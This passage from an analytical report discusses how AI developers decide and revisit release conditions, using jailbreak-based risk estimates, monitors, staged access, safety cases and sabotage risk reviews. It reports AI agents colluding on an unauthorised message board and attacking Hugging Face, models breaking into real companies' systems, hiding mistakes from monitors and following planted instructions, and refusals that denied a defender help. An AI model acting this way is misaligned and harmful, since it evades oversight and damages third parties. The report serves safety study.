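The unprotected model would add 6.6 successful attacks a year, and the protected one would add 1.4. If each attack does $1 million of damage, launching the protected model would add $1.4 million of expected harm a year. Fernhill can compare this with the maximum harm it had decided to accept.

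Whether the safeguards are good enough depends on such a limit. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that thresholds of this kind would allow transparent decisions about release. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also recommends basing misuse thresholds on expected harm, because expected harm reflects both what a model can do and how the developer releases it. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It published many test results to support this conclusion, but no estimate of the remaining harm.

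### How much the estimate depends on its assumptions

Red-teamers can't measure how long criminals will keep trying. If all 100 gangs in the example persisted for 26 weeks, Fernhill's model would add 6 successful attacks a year instead of 1.4, even if the red-team results stayed the same. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) deals with this kind of uncertainty by asking experts for ranges and running many simulations, which produces a spread of possible risks. A developer could then check how much of the spread lies above its limit.

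Clymer and colleagues also assume that the assistant doesn't change the number of attempts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives tentative results from nine risk models that cast doubt on this. In those models, AI increased risk by raising the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, and no single factor dominated. If easy access to AI drew in another 100 gangs like the first, Fernhill's model would add 3.7 successful attacks a year. Doubling the number of attempts in both worlds would give an increase of only 2.8, so using the same cautious estimate for both doesn't fix the problem.

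Another assumption is that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. Real attackers could get the blocked information elsewhere and use the assistant only for the rest. They could also share a jailbreak, so their attempts wouldn't be independent. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose cautious figures. They also warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies for no benefit.

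The red team must be at least as capable as the attackers it represents. Clymer and colleagues want the developer to hire people with a record of getting past safeguards, pay them well for success and make sure they own no shares in the company. The red-teamers may choose the easiest requests first, which real attackers often can't do, so this part of the test probably overstates the risk.

The argument's claim that the model will behave the same way in tests and in use has weakened the most. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues could support it by saying that language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. But Astra can hide most of its deliberate mistakes from a monitor when told to, so a developer making the same claim now would need new evidence.

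### Responding after launch

Safeguards can weaken after launch because many more people start looking for ways round them. Clymer and colleagues give their imaginary developer three policies for this:

- Before launch, it tests the model and its safeguards, and releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the limit.
- After launch, the red team keeps working, sometimes for months on one approach. It may search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them from criminals, as a real attacker could.
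- If the estimate is heading above the limit, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden collapse of the safeguards to check whether acting within a month is fast enough. In the simulation, somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any request, and the assistant then behaves as if it had no safeguards. The risk takes time to rise because novices need time to use the help they get. In the example, it took three months to pass the limit, so a developer that acted within one month would have time to spare.

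That result depends on harm happening slowly, which is more plausible for some threats than for others. OpenAI makes a similar assumption about biological threats. It expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about a single answer that gets past the safeguards. Cyberattacks can be much faster. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to take over AISI's hardest practice network. If a criminal with a working jailbreak could do the same to a real company, the attack would be over weeks before the developer's deadline. Clymer and colleagues say their approach probably wouldn't work for such fast threats, and leave them as an open problem.

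Safeguards against fast attacks need to act while the attack is happening. OpenAI has filters that can block an answer while Astra is producing it. A separate monitor for unauthorised actions can pause the agent, but the agent keeps working while the monitor checks it, and OpenAI warns that harm may occur before the monitor pauses it. For some API requests, the monitor can only send an alert. A developer facing fast attacks therefore can't rely much on fixes after launch, and needs stronger evidence before launch that the full system will stop these attacks.

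## Choosing release conditions and knowing when to reopen the decision

A developer that doesn't trust its safeguards against every possible user can still release a model to only some users, or release it to everyone with its most dangerous abilities blocked. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Nine weeks later, it publicly released a model that was slightly better at hacking, with filters that passed risky requests to a weaker model. The evidence about hacking ability had hardly changed, but Anthropic had built new safeguards, so it could choose different release conditions.

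### Matching the condition to the risk

A release condition works only if it interferes with a step in the threat model. Identity checks may keep a ransomware gang away from Fernhill's model, but they won't stop the model from deleting an honest customer's files. Encrypting the weights makes them harder to steal, but doesn't stop a criminal with a valid account from using the model. So a developer has to work out who or what would cause each remaining harm before choosing a condition.

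| Remaining risk | Conditions that suit it | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| People misuse the model | Identity checks, access for vetted users only, filters on requests and answers | Stop a vetted user who turns malicious, or a thief who takes over that user's account |
| The model acts without permission | Monitoring that can pause it, user confirmation before serious actions | Undo what the model did before the pause |
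| Someone steals the model, or it escapes | Encryption, access controls, isolated networks | Prevent misuse through the ordinary product |
| The developer is unsure how the model or its safeguards will perform | Release to a small group first, then to more people | Reveal failures too rare to occur in the small group |

A staged release may reveal less than developers expect. Suppose a model wrongly deletes a customer's data once in 100,000 uses. A pilot of 10,000 uses has only about a 10 per cent chance of producing at least one such deletion, and the developer would need about 300,000 uses for a 95 per cent chance. The first users may also differ from later ones. Vetted security teams can reveal a lot about how a model behaves on long tasks, but little about how criminals will attack its filters, because the vetting keeps criminals out.

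### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic began its staged release of Mythos Preview inside the company. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, so for the first time Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before giving staff wide access, to check that the model wouldn't damage internal systems. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February. The review didn't catch everything. Anthropic later described problematic actions by early internal versions, and problems with its own safety processes that it found only after using the model internally.

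In tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would offer the model only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. This programme, Project Glasswing, gave defenders a chance to fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary.

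Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, although its safety policy did not require this. The company had concluded under the policy that catastrophic risks remained low, and it states that its decision did not stem from the policy. If Anthropic had treated its formal thresholds as the only reason to set a release condition, it would have had no reason to hold the model back.

A wider release depended on better safeguards. While it was expanding Project Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for general access. In the month before its next launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. On 9 June it released one model in two configurations:

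- **Claude Fable 5** is for general use. It has classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers) for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the building of frontier language models, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities into a competing one.
- **Claude Mythos 5** has the same weights, but Anthropic lifts some of the safeguards for vetted users. Glasswing partners got it without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards, but with the cyber ones still in place.

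This arrangement gives each group only the dangerous abilities its work requires, so someone who stole a biologist's account would still face the cyber safeguards.

When a classifier detects a risky request in one of Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5, and the app tells the user. After a false alarm, the user still gets help, but from a weaker model. A criminal whose request triggers the classifier gets only what Opus 4.8, which was already on sale, would provide. The main danger is a harmful request that the classifier misses, because Fable 5 then answers with its full ability. Anthropic reported that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak, although AISI had made progress towards one in a short test.

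Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. An attacker can split a harmful project into requests that each look innocent, and the company can use the stored conversations to spot the pattern later.

Anthropic changed one of Fable 5's release conditions after two days. The safeguard against building rival frontier models at first did not tell users when it triggered. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust takes time, whereas a hidden safeguard could be targeted more narrowly and allow an earlier launch. Anthropic called its choice of a hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguard visible. The change log of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 records the change on 11 June. A hidden safeguard could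 also mislead outside testers, who might mistake its effects for a weakness of the model.

### OpenAI's conditions for Astra

OpenAI set its first conditions on GPT-6 Astra before release, because a model that can break into networks is already a danger to the company training it. It encrypted the saved copies of the model and limited who could open them. Each Astra model had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, followed by a period of restricted use before OpenAI made it widely available as a coding agent. A monitor covered every internal run in which Astra used tools, and could page people who were able to stop it.

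OpenAI based its public monitoring system on its internal one, and it covers ChatGPT, Codex and the main API. If the system pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and let Astra continue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the task stops if it is running through the API. One older interface, the Chat Completions API, has no such monitoring because Astra can't reason and use tools there at the same time. OpenAI also has Astra ask for approval before making purchases and sending certain messages, but this policy barely reduced Astra's errors in tests, so the monitor and the model's training matter more.

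To limit misuse, OpenAI varies what Astra will do according to how much it trusts the account. Ordinary users can get help with everyday security work. For accounts that look risky, OpenAI can switch on a stricter setting under which Astra refuses most requests that could serve either defence or attack. Vetted defenders can apply for Daybreak Blue, which gives them help with more tasks. With standard access, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of tasks that involved building a demonstration exploit, and with Daybreak Blue it completed 92 per cent. On simulated attacks like those companies commission against their own systems, the completion rate rose from 7.4 to 76.9 per cent.

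These results show that the access limit greatly affects what a user can do. A Daybreak Blue account would therefore be valuable to a thief, and OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5 per cent of a separate set of advanced cyber requests, so vetting doesn't remove every block. OpenAI staged this access, starting with a small group of testers for advanced security work and expanding Daybreak Blue afterwards.

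OpenAI and Anthropic each sell one model with different abilities unlocked for different people, but they handle suspicious requests differently. Anthropic's Fable 5 passes the request to a weaker model, while OpenAI's system refuses it, blocks the answer or pauses the task. A weaker model is a good substitute when a user wants a question answered. It is less useful when an agent is deleting the wrong files, because the agent needs to stop.

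### What the conditions cost

Most of the people these conditions affect are innocent. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's classifiers triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Suppose they trigger in 4 per cent of a million sessions, and that 100 of the million are malicious. Even if the classifiers catch all 100, the other 39,900 sessions they trigger in will be innocent. Preventing one severe attack could still justify making many thousands of answers slightly worse, but the developer needs to know it is making that trade.

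Release restrictions burden some users more than others. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, which made little difference to most programmers but made the model nearly useless to biologists. The company argued that the alternative was to delay the release for everyone by weeks or months.

Model refusals can deny defenders help during an attack. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but they refused, so it used an open Chinese model instead. The refusals didn't hinder the attackers, and they pushed a legitimate user towards a model that Anthropic couldn't monitor. Programmes for vetted users can prevent this, but only for organisations that join before an attack.

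OpenAI warned that Astra's checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and tasks unrelated to security. Long tasks are more likely to be interrupted because each step could trigger a false alarm. If a monitor wrongly stopped one step in 1,000, a 500-step task would have a 39 per cent chance of being interrupted.

Developers bear some of the burden too. OpenAI estimates that its internal monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models for the monitored work. Anthropic has acknowledged that keeping business customers' data for 30 days has hurt it with those customers. These burdens pressure a company to loosen its conditions, so it needs to measure false alarms and missed attacks together. If it counts only complaints, it will probably loosen the conditions too far.

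### What OpenAI changed after the Hugging Face incident

A launch approval applies to the system the developer tested, under the safeguards and assumptions in place at the time. The developer should reopen the decision when something happens that could change a result it relied on. An incident can be reason to reopen it even if the model awaiting release wasn't involved.

Other OpenAI agents, not Astra, broke into Hugging Face during the ExploitGym tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

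OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. This is plausible, but a known attack is easier to stop in a test than it is to stop the first time it happens. Conditions on a product also offer no protection when the developer runs the same model internally without them. OpenAI had focused its internal monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

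OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company first stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also made several lasting changes:

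- It isolated code written by models more strictly from other systems.
- It redesigned its networks so that breaking into one service would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.
- It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. From 7 August, it monitored all of Astra's tool use.
- It set a deadline for alarms. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring brings concerning activity to light. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

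The last rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Together, the two deadlines allow about an hour before a pause. That may be fast enough to interrupt a break-in that takes many hours, but it is too slow to stop an agent from deleting a database, which can take seconds.

OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place. These changes affected Astra because its training relied on the same research environment that had failed in July.

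The incident also raised the threat of agents on separate tasks finding each other and cooperating, which OpenAI's earlier tests had not covered. In one new test, an agent with a browsing task comes across a simulated message board whose posts urge it to take actions such as disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84 per cent of runs and followed the instructions in 52 per cent. Astra engaged in 27 per cent and never followed the instructions. None of the new tests measured whether agents working for the same user in Codex communicate with each other, although OpenAI had noticed this behaviour internally.

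### New versions, new products and corrected tests

Approval of one model is little evidence that a related model with a similar name is ready to launch. On 22 September, OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to Astra's system card. OpenAI used the same types of data and training for them as for Astra, but their test results differed.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
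|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused cyber jailbreak prompts | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |
| Tried to communicate on the message board | 84% | 27% | 26% | 0% |
| Followed the board's unauthorised instructions | 52% | 0% | 11% | 0% |

If OpenAI had relied on Astra's results, it would have missed GPT-6 Sol's 11 per cent result. It also set different release conditions for the two cheaper models than for Astra. It treated them as High for cybersecurity, one level below Astra, and gave them the safeguards it had used for their GPT-5.6 predecessors.

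A developer doesn't have to repeat every test for every version. OpenAI didn't test GPT-6 Luna for Critical ability in biology, because the model had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the tests for the High level. This is reasonable if a model that does worse on the easier tests is also likely to do worse on the harder ones. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers a biology model made by training GPT-5.5 further. OpenAI released the model only to trusted organisations and left out results from areas where its abilities matched those of GPT-5.5. Leaving them out is justified only if OpenAI can show that the extra training didn't change the model's abilities in those areas.

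Updates can come quickly. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum to Astra's card for GPT-6.1 Terra, and another for an update to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October, just over five weeks after Luna's first results. A customer that approved Luna in September should check whether its own tests still apply, even though the product's name hasn't changed.

A new product built on an unchanged model also needs a review, because it can give the model more time, more permissions or different users. For example, OpenAI's dots agents needed a new test for long chains of tasks.

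Corrections to old tests matter when the release decision relied on the affected result. OpenAI's corrected health scores for Astra were irrelevant to whether its cyber safeguards were strong enough, so a note in the system card was sufficient. OpenAI also slightly updated several alignment tests and reran them. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of attacking the honeypot rose from 55.4 to 59.6 per cent, while Astra's stayed at zero, so the case for releasing Astra was no weaker.

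Suppose, though, that Fernhill discovers its red team tested a stricter filter than the one customers have. With the customers' filter, the team breaks in on 12 of 50 attempts instead of 3. Fernhill's managers should restrict access while they reconsider the release, even if the product hasn't changed and no customer has reported an attack, because they approved it on the basis of results from the wrong filter.

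### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government can also withdraw permission while the developer still believes its evidence is sound. On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a US export control order barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone.

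The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the method as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It also objected that if recalling a model over one narrow bypass became the general standard, it would stop nearly all frontier releases.

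Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the reported results gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere.

A few easy flaws are weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked, because somebody has to test separately whether it would work on harder targets. Anthropic reported that the technique exposed none of the model's unusual hacking abilities, and that US government testers considered both the old and new safeguards extremely strong. But the order gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders can't judge whether the government had reasons that Anthropic's tests didn't address.

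Nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model, and this was part of the problem. Anthropic has since proposed a scoring system, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak's score depends on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique might have scored high for ease of use, since it needed little more than an ordinary request, but low for added ability. A developer and a government could still disagree about how to weigh the two.

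Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupted more harmless coding work. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. Mythos 5 was the configuration with fewer safeguards, but only vetted organisations could use it. Four days later the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 as well, and Anthropic and the Engadget article *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* both reported that access would return on 1 July.

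Anthropic could at least switch the models off, which would have been impossible if it had published the weights, but it could not do so for only some users. A developer can prepare for such an order by working out which groups of users it can identify and cut off separately. Otherwise, it may have to suspend access for everyone to comply with a restriction on some users.

### Loosening a condition

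Reopening a decision can also lead to fewer restrictions. On 7 August Anthropic replaced the broad biology classifier it had launched with Fable 5. It had rewritten the rules with advice from experts, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model fell by about 85 per cent in testing. Fable 5 could now help people with laboratory results, symptoms and coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional researchers gained much less.

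Loosening a safeguard needs the same kind of evidence as introducing one. A developer could cut false alarms by 85 per cent by making its classifier less sensitive, but the classifier would then miss more attacks. To show that the classifier has become more accurate, the developer has to test the old and new versions on the same harmful requests, including attempts to disguise them. Anthropic's announcement gives the fall in interruptions but no matching figure for harmful requests that get through.

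## Putting the evidence into a written case and having it reviewed

Anthropic reported how much less often Fable 5's new biology classifier interrupted people, but not how many harmful requests still got through. A gap like that is much easier to notice in a written case that states its conclusion and lists everything the conclusion depends on than in an announcement or a long system card.

A safety case does this for a whole launch. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide it into four parts:

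- **Objectives** state what must be true for the system to be safe enough. This is the top claim.
- **Scope** covers the version, the safeguards, who has access and how long the case holds.
- **Arguments** break the top claim into smaller claims and explain why these add up to it.
- **Evidence** supports the smaller claims, with an account of how the developer produced it.

The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. In the group's sketch, the objective is to keep the chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. No test can show this directly, because by the rule of three it would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. The developer has to argue for it indirectly, for instance by showing that the model lacks an ability that every route to such an event requires.

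The sketch also has an expiry condition. It allows for a year of improvement from better prompts and supporting software, and for some further training. Once the model has improved by more than that, the developer must write a new case.

A safety case has to do more than show that a developer followed its safety framework. If the developer shows that a model falls below every threshold in the framework, Buhl and colleagues also want it to explain why a model below those thresholds is safe to release.

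### A small example

Suppose Fernhill also sells an agent that does routine maintenance on clinics' computers, and its staff worry that the agent will delete patient records by mistake. They set the acceptable risk at fewer than one expected permanent loss in the first six months. Their case covers one version of the agent, sold only to small clinics.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Objection that would defeat it |
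|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrongly deletes records in at most 1 task in 10,000 | 30,000 test tasks with no deletion | The test tasks resemble the clinics' work | Clinics use software that the tests left out |
| Clinics can restore at least 95% of the deleted records | 60 clinics each tried to restore a file, and all succeeded | The backups survive the deletion | The agent can delete the backups too |
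| Clinics give the agent at most 100,000 tasks | The billing system enforces a cap | The system counts every task | A reseller runs tasks that it doesn't count |

The argument combines these in a short calculation. At one deletion per 10,000 tasks, the maximum of 100,000 tasks gives 10 expected deletions. Clinics fail to restore 5 per cent of deletions, so the expected number of permanent losses is 0.5, half of what Fernhill can accept.

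A reviewer then checks the permissions of the agent's account at each of the 60 clinics. At 24 of them, the account can delete the backups. If the agent always deletes the backups along with the records at those clinics, about 4 of the 10 deletions will be permanent, as will 5 per cent of the other 6. That makes 4.3 expected losses, more than four times the limit.

All of Fernhill's evidence is still true. The agent passed 30,000 tasks, and 60 clinics restored a file, but nobody had tried restoring one with the backups gone. Safety engineers call an objection like this a defeater. Some defeaters cast doubt on the evidence itself, such as a discovery that the testers misconfigured the tests. This one casts doubt on the inference from "clinics can restore files" to "clinics can restore files that this agent has deleted".

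Fernhill can fix the case by selling only to clinics that keep their backups under a separate account. This returns the estimate to 0.5 and adds a release condition to the scope.

### From a reactor fire to language models

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that this was part of a change in how regulators worked. They set goals and left each operator to show how it met them, instead of checking that it had followed fixed rules. Britain extended the approach to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, to railways after two disasters in the same period, and to high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Defence and aviation use it too. The approach is appealing for AI because detailed rules may be out of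 date within months.

The best-known warning about safety cases also comes from military aviation. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that many of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for decades, and had treated the case as paperwork. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work, and that industries adopt them mostly because they seem sensible.

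Buhl's group and a separate group led by Clymer both proposed safety cases for frontier AI in 2024. AISI started a research programme on them the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks. Clymer later led the work on the misuse safety case.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think the AI field has adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. In older industries, work on a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. AI safety cases mostly start with a finished model and try to justify releasing it. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development. Bird-strike tests are only one part of the argument that an engine is safe. For an AI developer, an equivalent engineering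 decision might be to change the training so that the model never learns much about weapons. They also criticise a published safety case about cyberattacks that uses test results as direct support for a claim of no risk, without arguing why those results are enough.

The criticism about timing is fair, but the comparison with engines is imperfect. An engine's designers can calculate how much stress a part will take and use a test to check the calculation, but nobody can yet calculate how a language model will behave by examining its weights. Even an AI developer that documents every training decision will therefore depend on tests far more than an engine maker does.

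Habli and colleagues make a different criticism, that the AI versions cover the model in isolation from where people will use it. Fernhill's case failed for this reason. The dangerous permission belonged to the clinics' accounts, so no test of the model would have revealed it.

### When each kind of argument stops working

The simplest argument is that a model lacks the ability to cause the harm. This argument holds regardless of the model's intentions or who is using it. It can also hold if the weights are stolen, provided it accounts for what a thief could add by further training. It fails once the model becomes capable enough to cause the harm, as Astra did in cybersecurity. It can also fail earlier, if the developer no longer trusts its tests to reveal everything the model can do.

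The developer then has to argue that safeguards will prevent the harm. This argument fails if attackers get past the safeguards faster than the developer can respond, or if the model's weights leak. If the threat is the model itself, the argument fails once the model can get past its monitors.

A third possibility is to argue from good alignment, meaning that the model won't cause the harm even though it could. This would be the most convenient argument for users, who would face fewer blocks and checks. But it depends heavily on tests of behaviour, which are weaker evidence if the model can recognise a test. It also gives little assurance against misuse, because a well-aligned model can still help a criminal who disguises the request. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of systems too capable for the first argument.

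These arguments depend on each other. The sabotage case in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) includes the claim that an alignment assessment found no dangerous, coherent goals in Claude Opus 4.6, followed by the claim that the model was unable to undermine that assessment. So the argument from alignment depends on an argument from inability. Monitoring has a similar weakness, because a monitor works only against a model that can't evade it. All of these arguments may get weaker at once when a model becomes more capable.

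### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic wrote a trial version of this kind of document before its policy required one. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the chance that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They rated it "very low, but not fully negligible", and published the report with two reviews, one internal and one by METR. METR used unredacted drafts and other private material for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

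The February 2026 risk report was the first under the new policy. Unlike a system card, which covers a model at release, a risk report covers all of the company's models, including those it runs only internally, and their safeguards. Anthropic expects to publish one every three to six months. Regular reports suit misalignment risk better than a review at launch, because a model can sabotage its developer's work before any customer has access. In a June progress report, METR (2026) called periodic company-wide assessment much more promising for this risk than assessing a single model when it goes public.

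Anthropic defines sabotage as a model using its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with them, or with the organisation's decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The February report describes eight ways this could happen, such as a model doing deliberately poor safety research, hiding a weakness in code for a later model to exploit, or corrupting the data used to train its successors. Anthropic again rated the risk very low but not negligible.

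In March, METR (2026) reviewed a separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and accepted its conclusion, but found that several of the smaller claims needed more analysis and experiments to support them. It disagreed mainly about how much the alignment assessment could detect. The assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, so METR thought it might have missed more.

METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence for a risk report, but a developer deciding whether to launch a model doesn't have it yet. Relying on it is also a milder form of the reasoning Haddon-Cave criticised in the Nimrod case.

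In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low". It noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the change seems to reflect a loss of certainty rather than a discovery that its models had become dangerous. The February argument had relied on the limits of Opus 4.6, which was unreliable on complex tasks, struggled with long software projects, and had limited ability to reason without writing its thoughts down. It claimed that the model was unable to undermine the assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, which is mainly about Mythos 5 and an internal model called "Model 2", claims only that strong covert capabilities are "unlikely". Among its limitations, it lists that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, and that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

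The two ratings don't cover exactly the same thing. Anthropic also replaced the category of sabotage with "misalignment in high-stakes settings", and gave the argument a new structure of eight main claims. One of them is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general, and still unknown to Anthropic, is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support it:

- Experience with earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely.
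- Experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour make it somewhat unlikely.
- The actual training of these models was somewhat unlikely to produce it.
- The alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

Adding up several moderate reasons is sensible, but their combined weight depends on how independent they are. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, and each of four independent reasons halves the odds. The chance of misalignment falls from 50 per cent to about 6. Now suppose all four reasons depend on the model not having deceived its testers, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it has. If the reasons provide no evidence in that case, the chance of misalignment is about 10 per cent instead of 6. A fifth reason that halved the odds but relied on the same assumption would reduce it only to about 8.

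Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment. Claude may well catch errors in the reasoning, but its opinion is weak evidence that Claude models aren't deceiving anyone.

### METR's review of October 2026

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the new argument on behalf of METR. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but changed no conclusions.

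METR's best guess was that Anthropic had the rating right, and that the risk from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But it reached that view mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

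That last doubt is the most damaging. Suppose a report like this would conclude "low" 95 per cent of the time when the risk really is low, and 60 per cent of the time when it isn't. Reading "low" should then multiply a reader's odds that the risk is low by only about 1.6. So METR can agree with the conclusion and still think the report does little to establish it.

METR's own reason for agreeing may also stop holding as models become more capable. In November it published a second review, this time of Anthropic's claims about models automating research and development, which is dangerous because progress could speed up beyond anyone's control. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. But METR thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.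 That threshold concerns research ability, not the ability to deceive, but METR's judgment is another sign that an argument from limited capability may not last long.

Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report would have had no way to find this out.

Even so, the public version contains some unflattering disclosures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses several of them in *Anthropic Risk Report*, including a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Another is that training had put grading pressure on models' written reasoning, which makes that reasoning less trustworthy as evidence.

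### Who gets to see the private evidence

Five days before METR's October review came out, Anthropic announced much deeper access than the reviewers had been given. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company has therefore started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Kanehiro Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reports that the team has six members, with company hardware and a place to work, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

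Preparing material for outside review had already helped Anthropic find an incident it had missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

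The fourth incident happened in January, in a test involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Nobody knew about it in March, when METR took some comfort from that model's weeks of public use without a major incident. Because it happened in a test, it doesn't contradict what METR wrote, but it shows how long a serious event can go unnoticed, even by the company whose model caused it.

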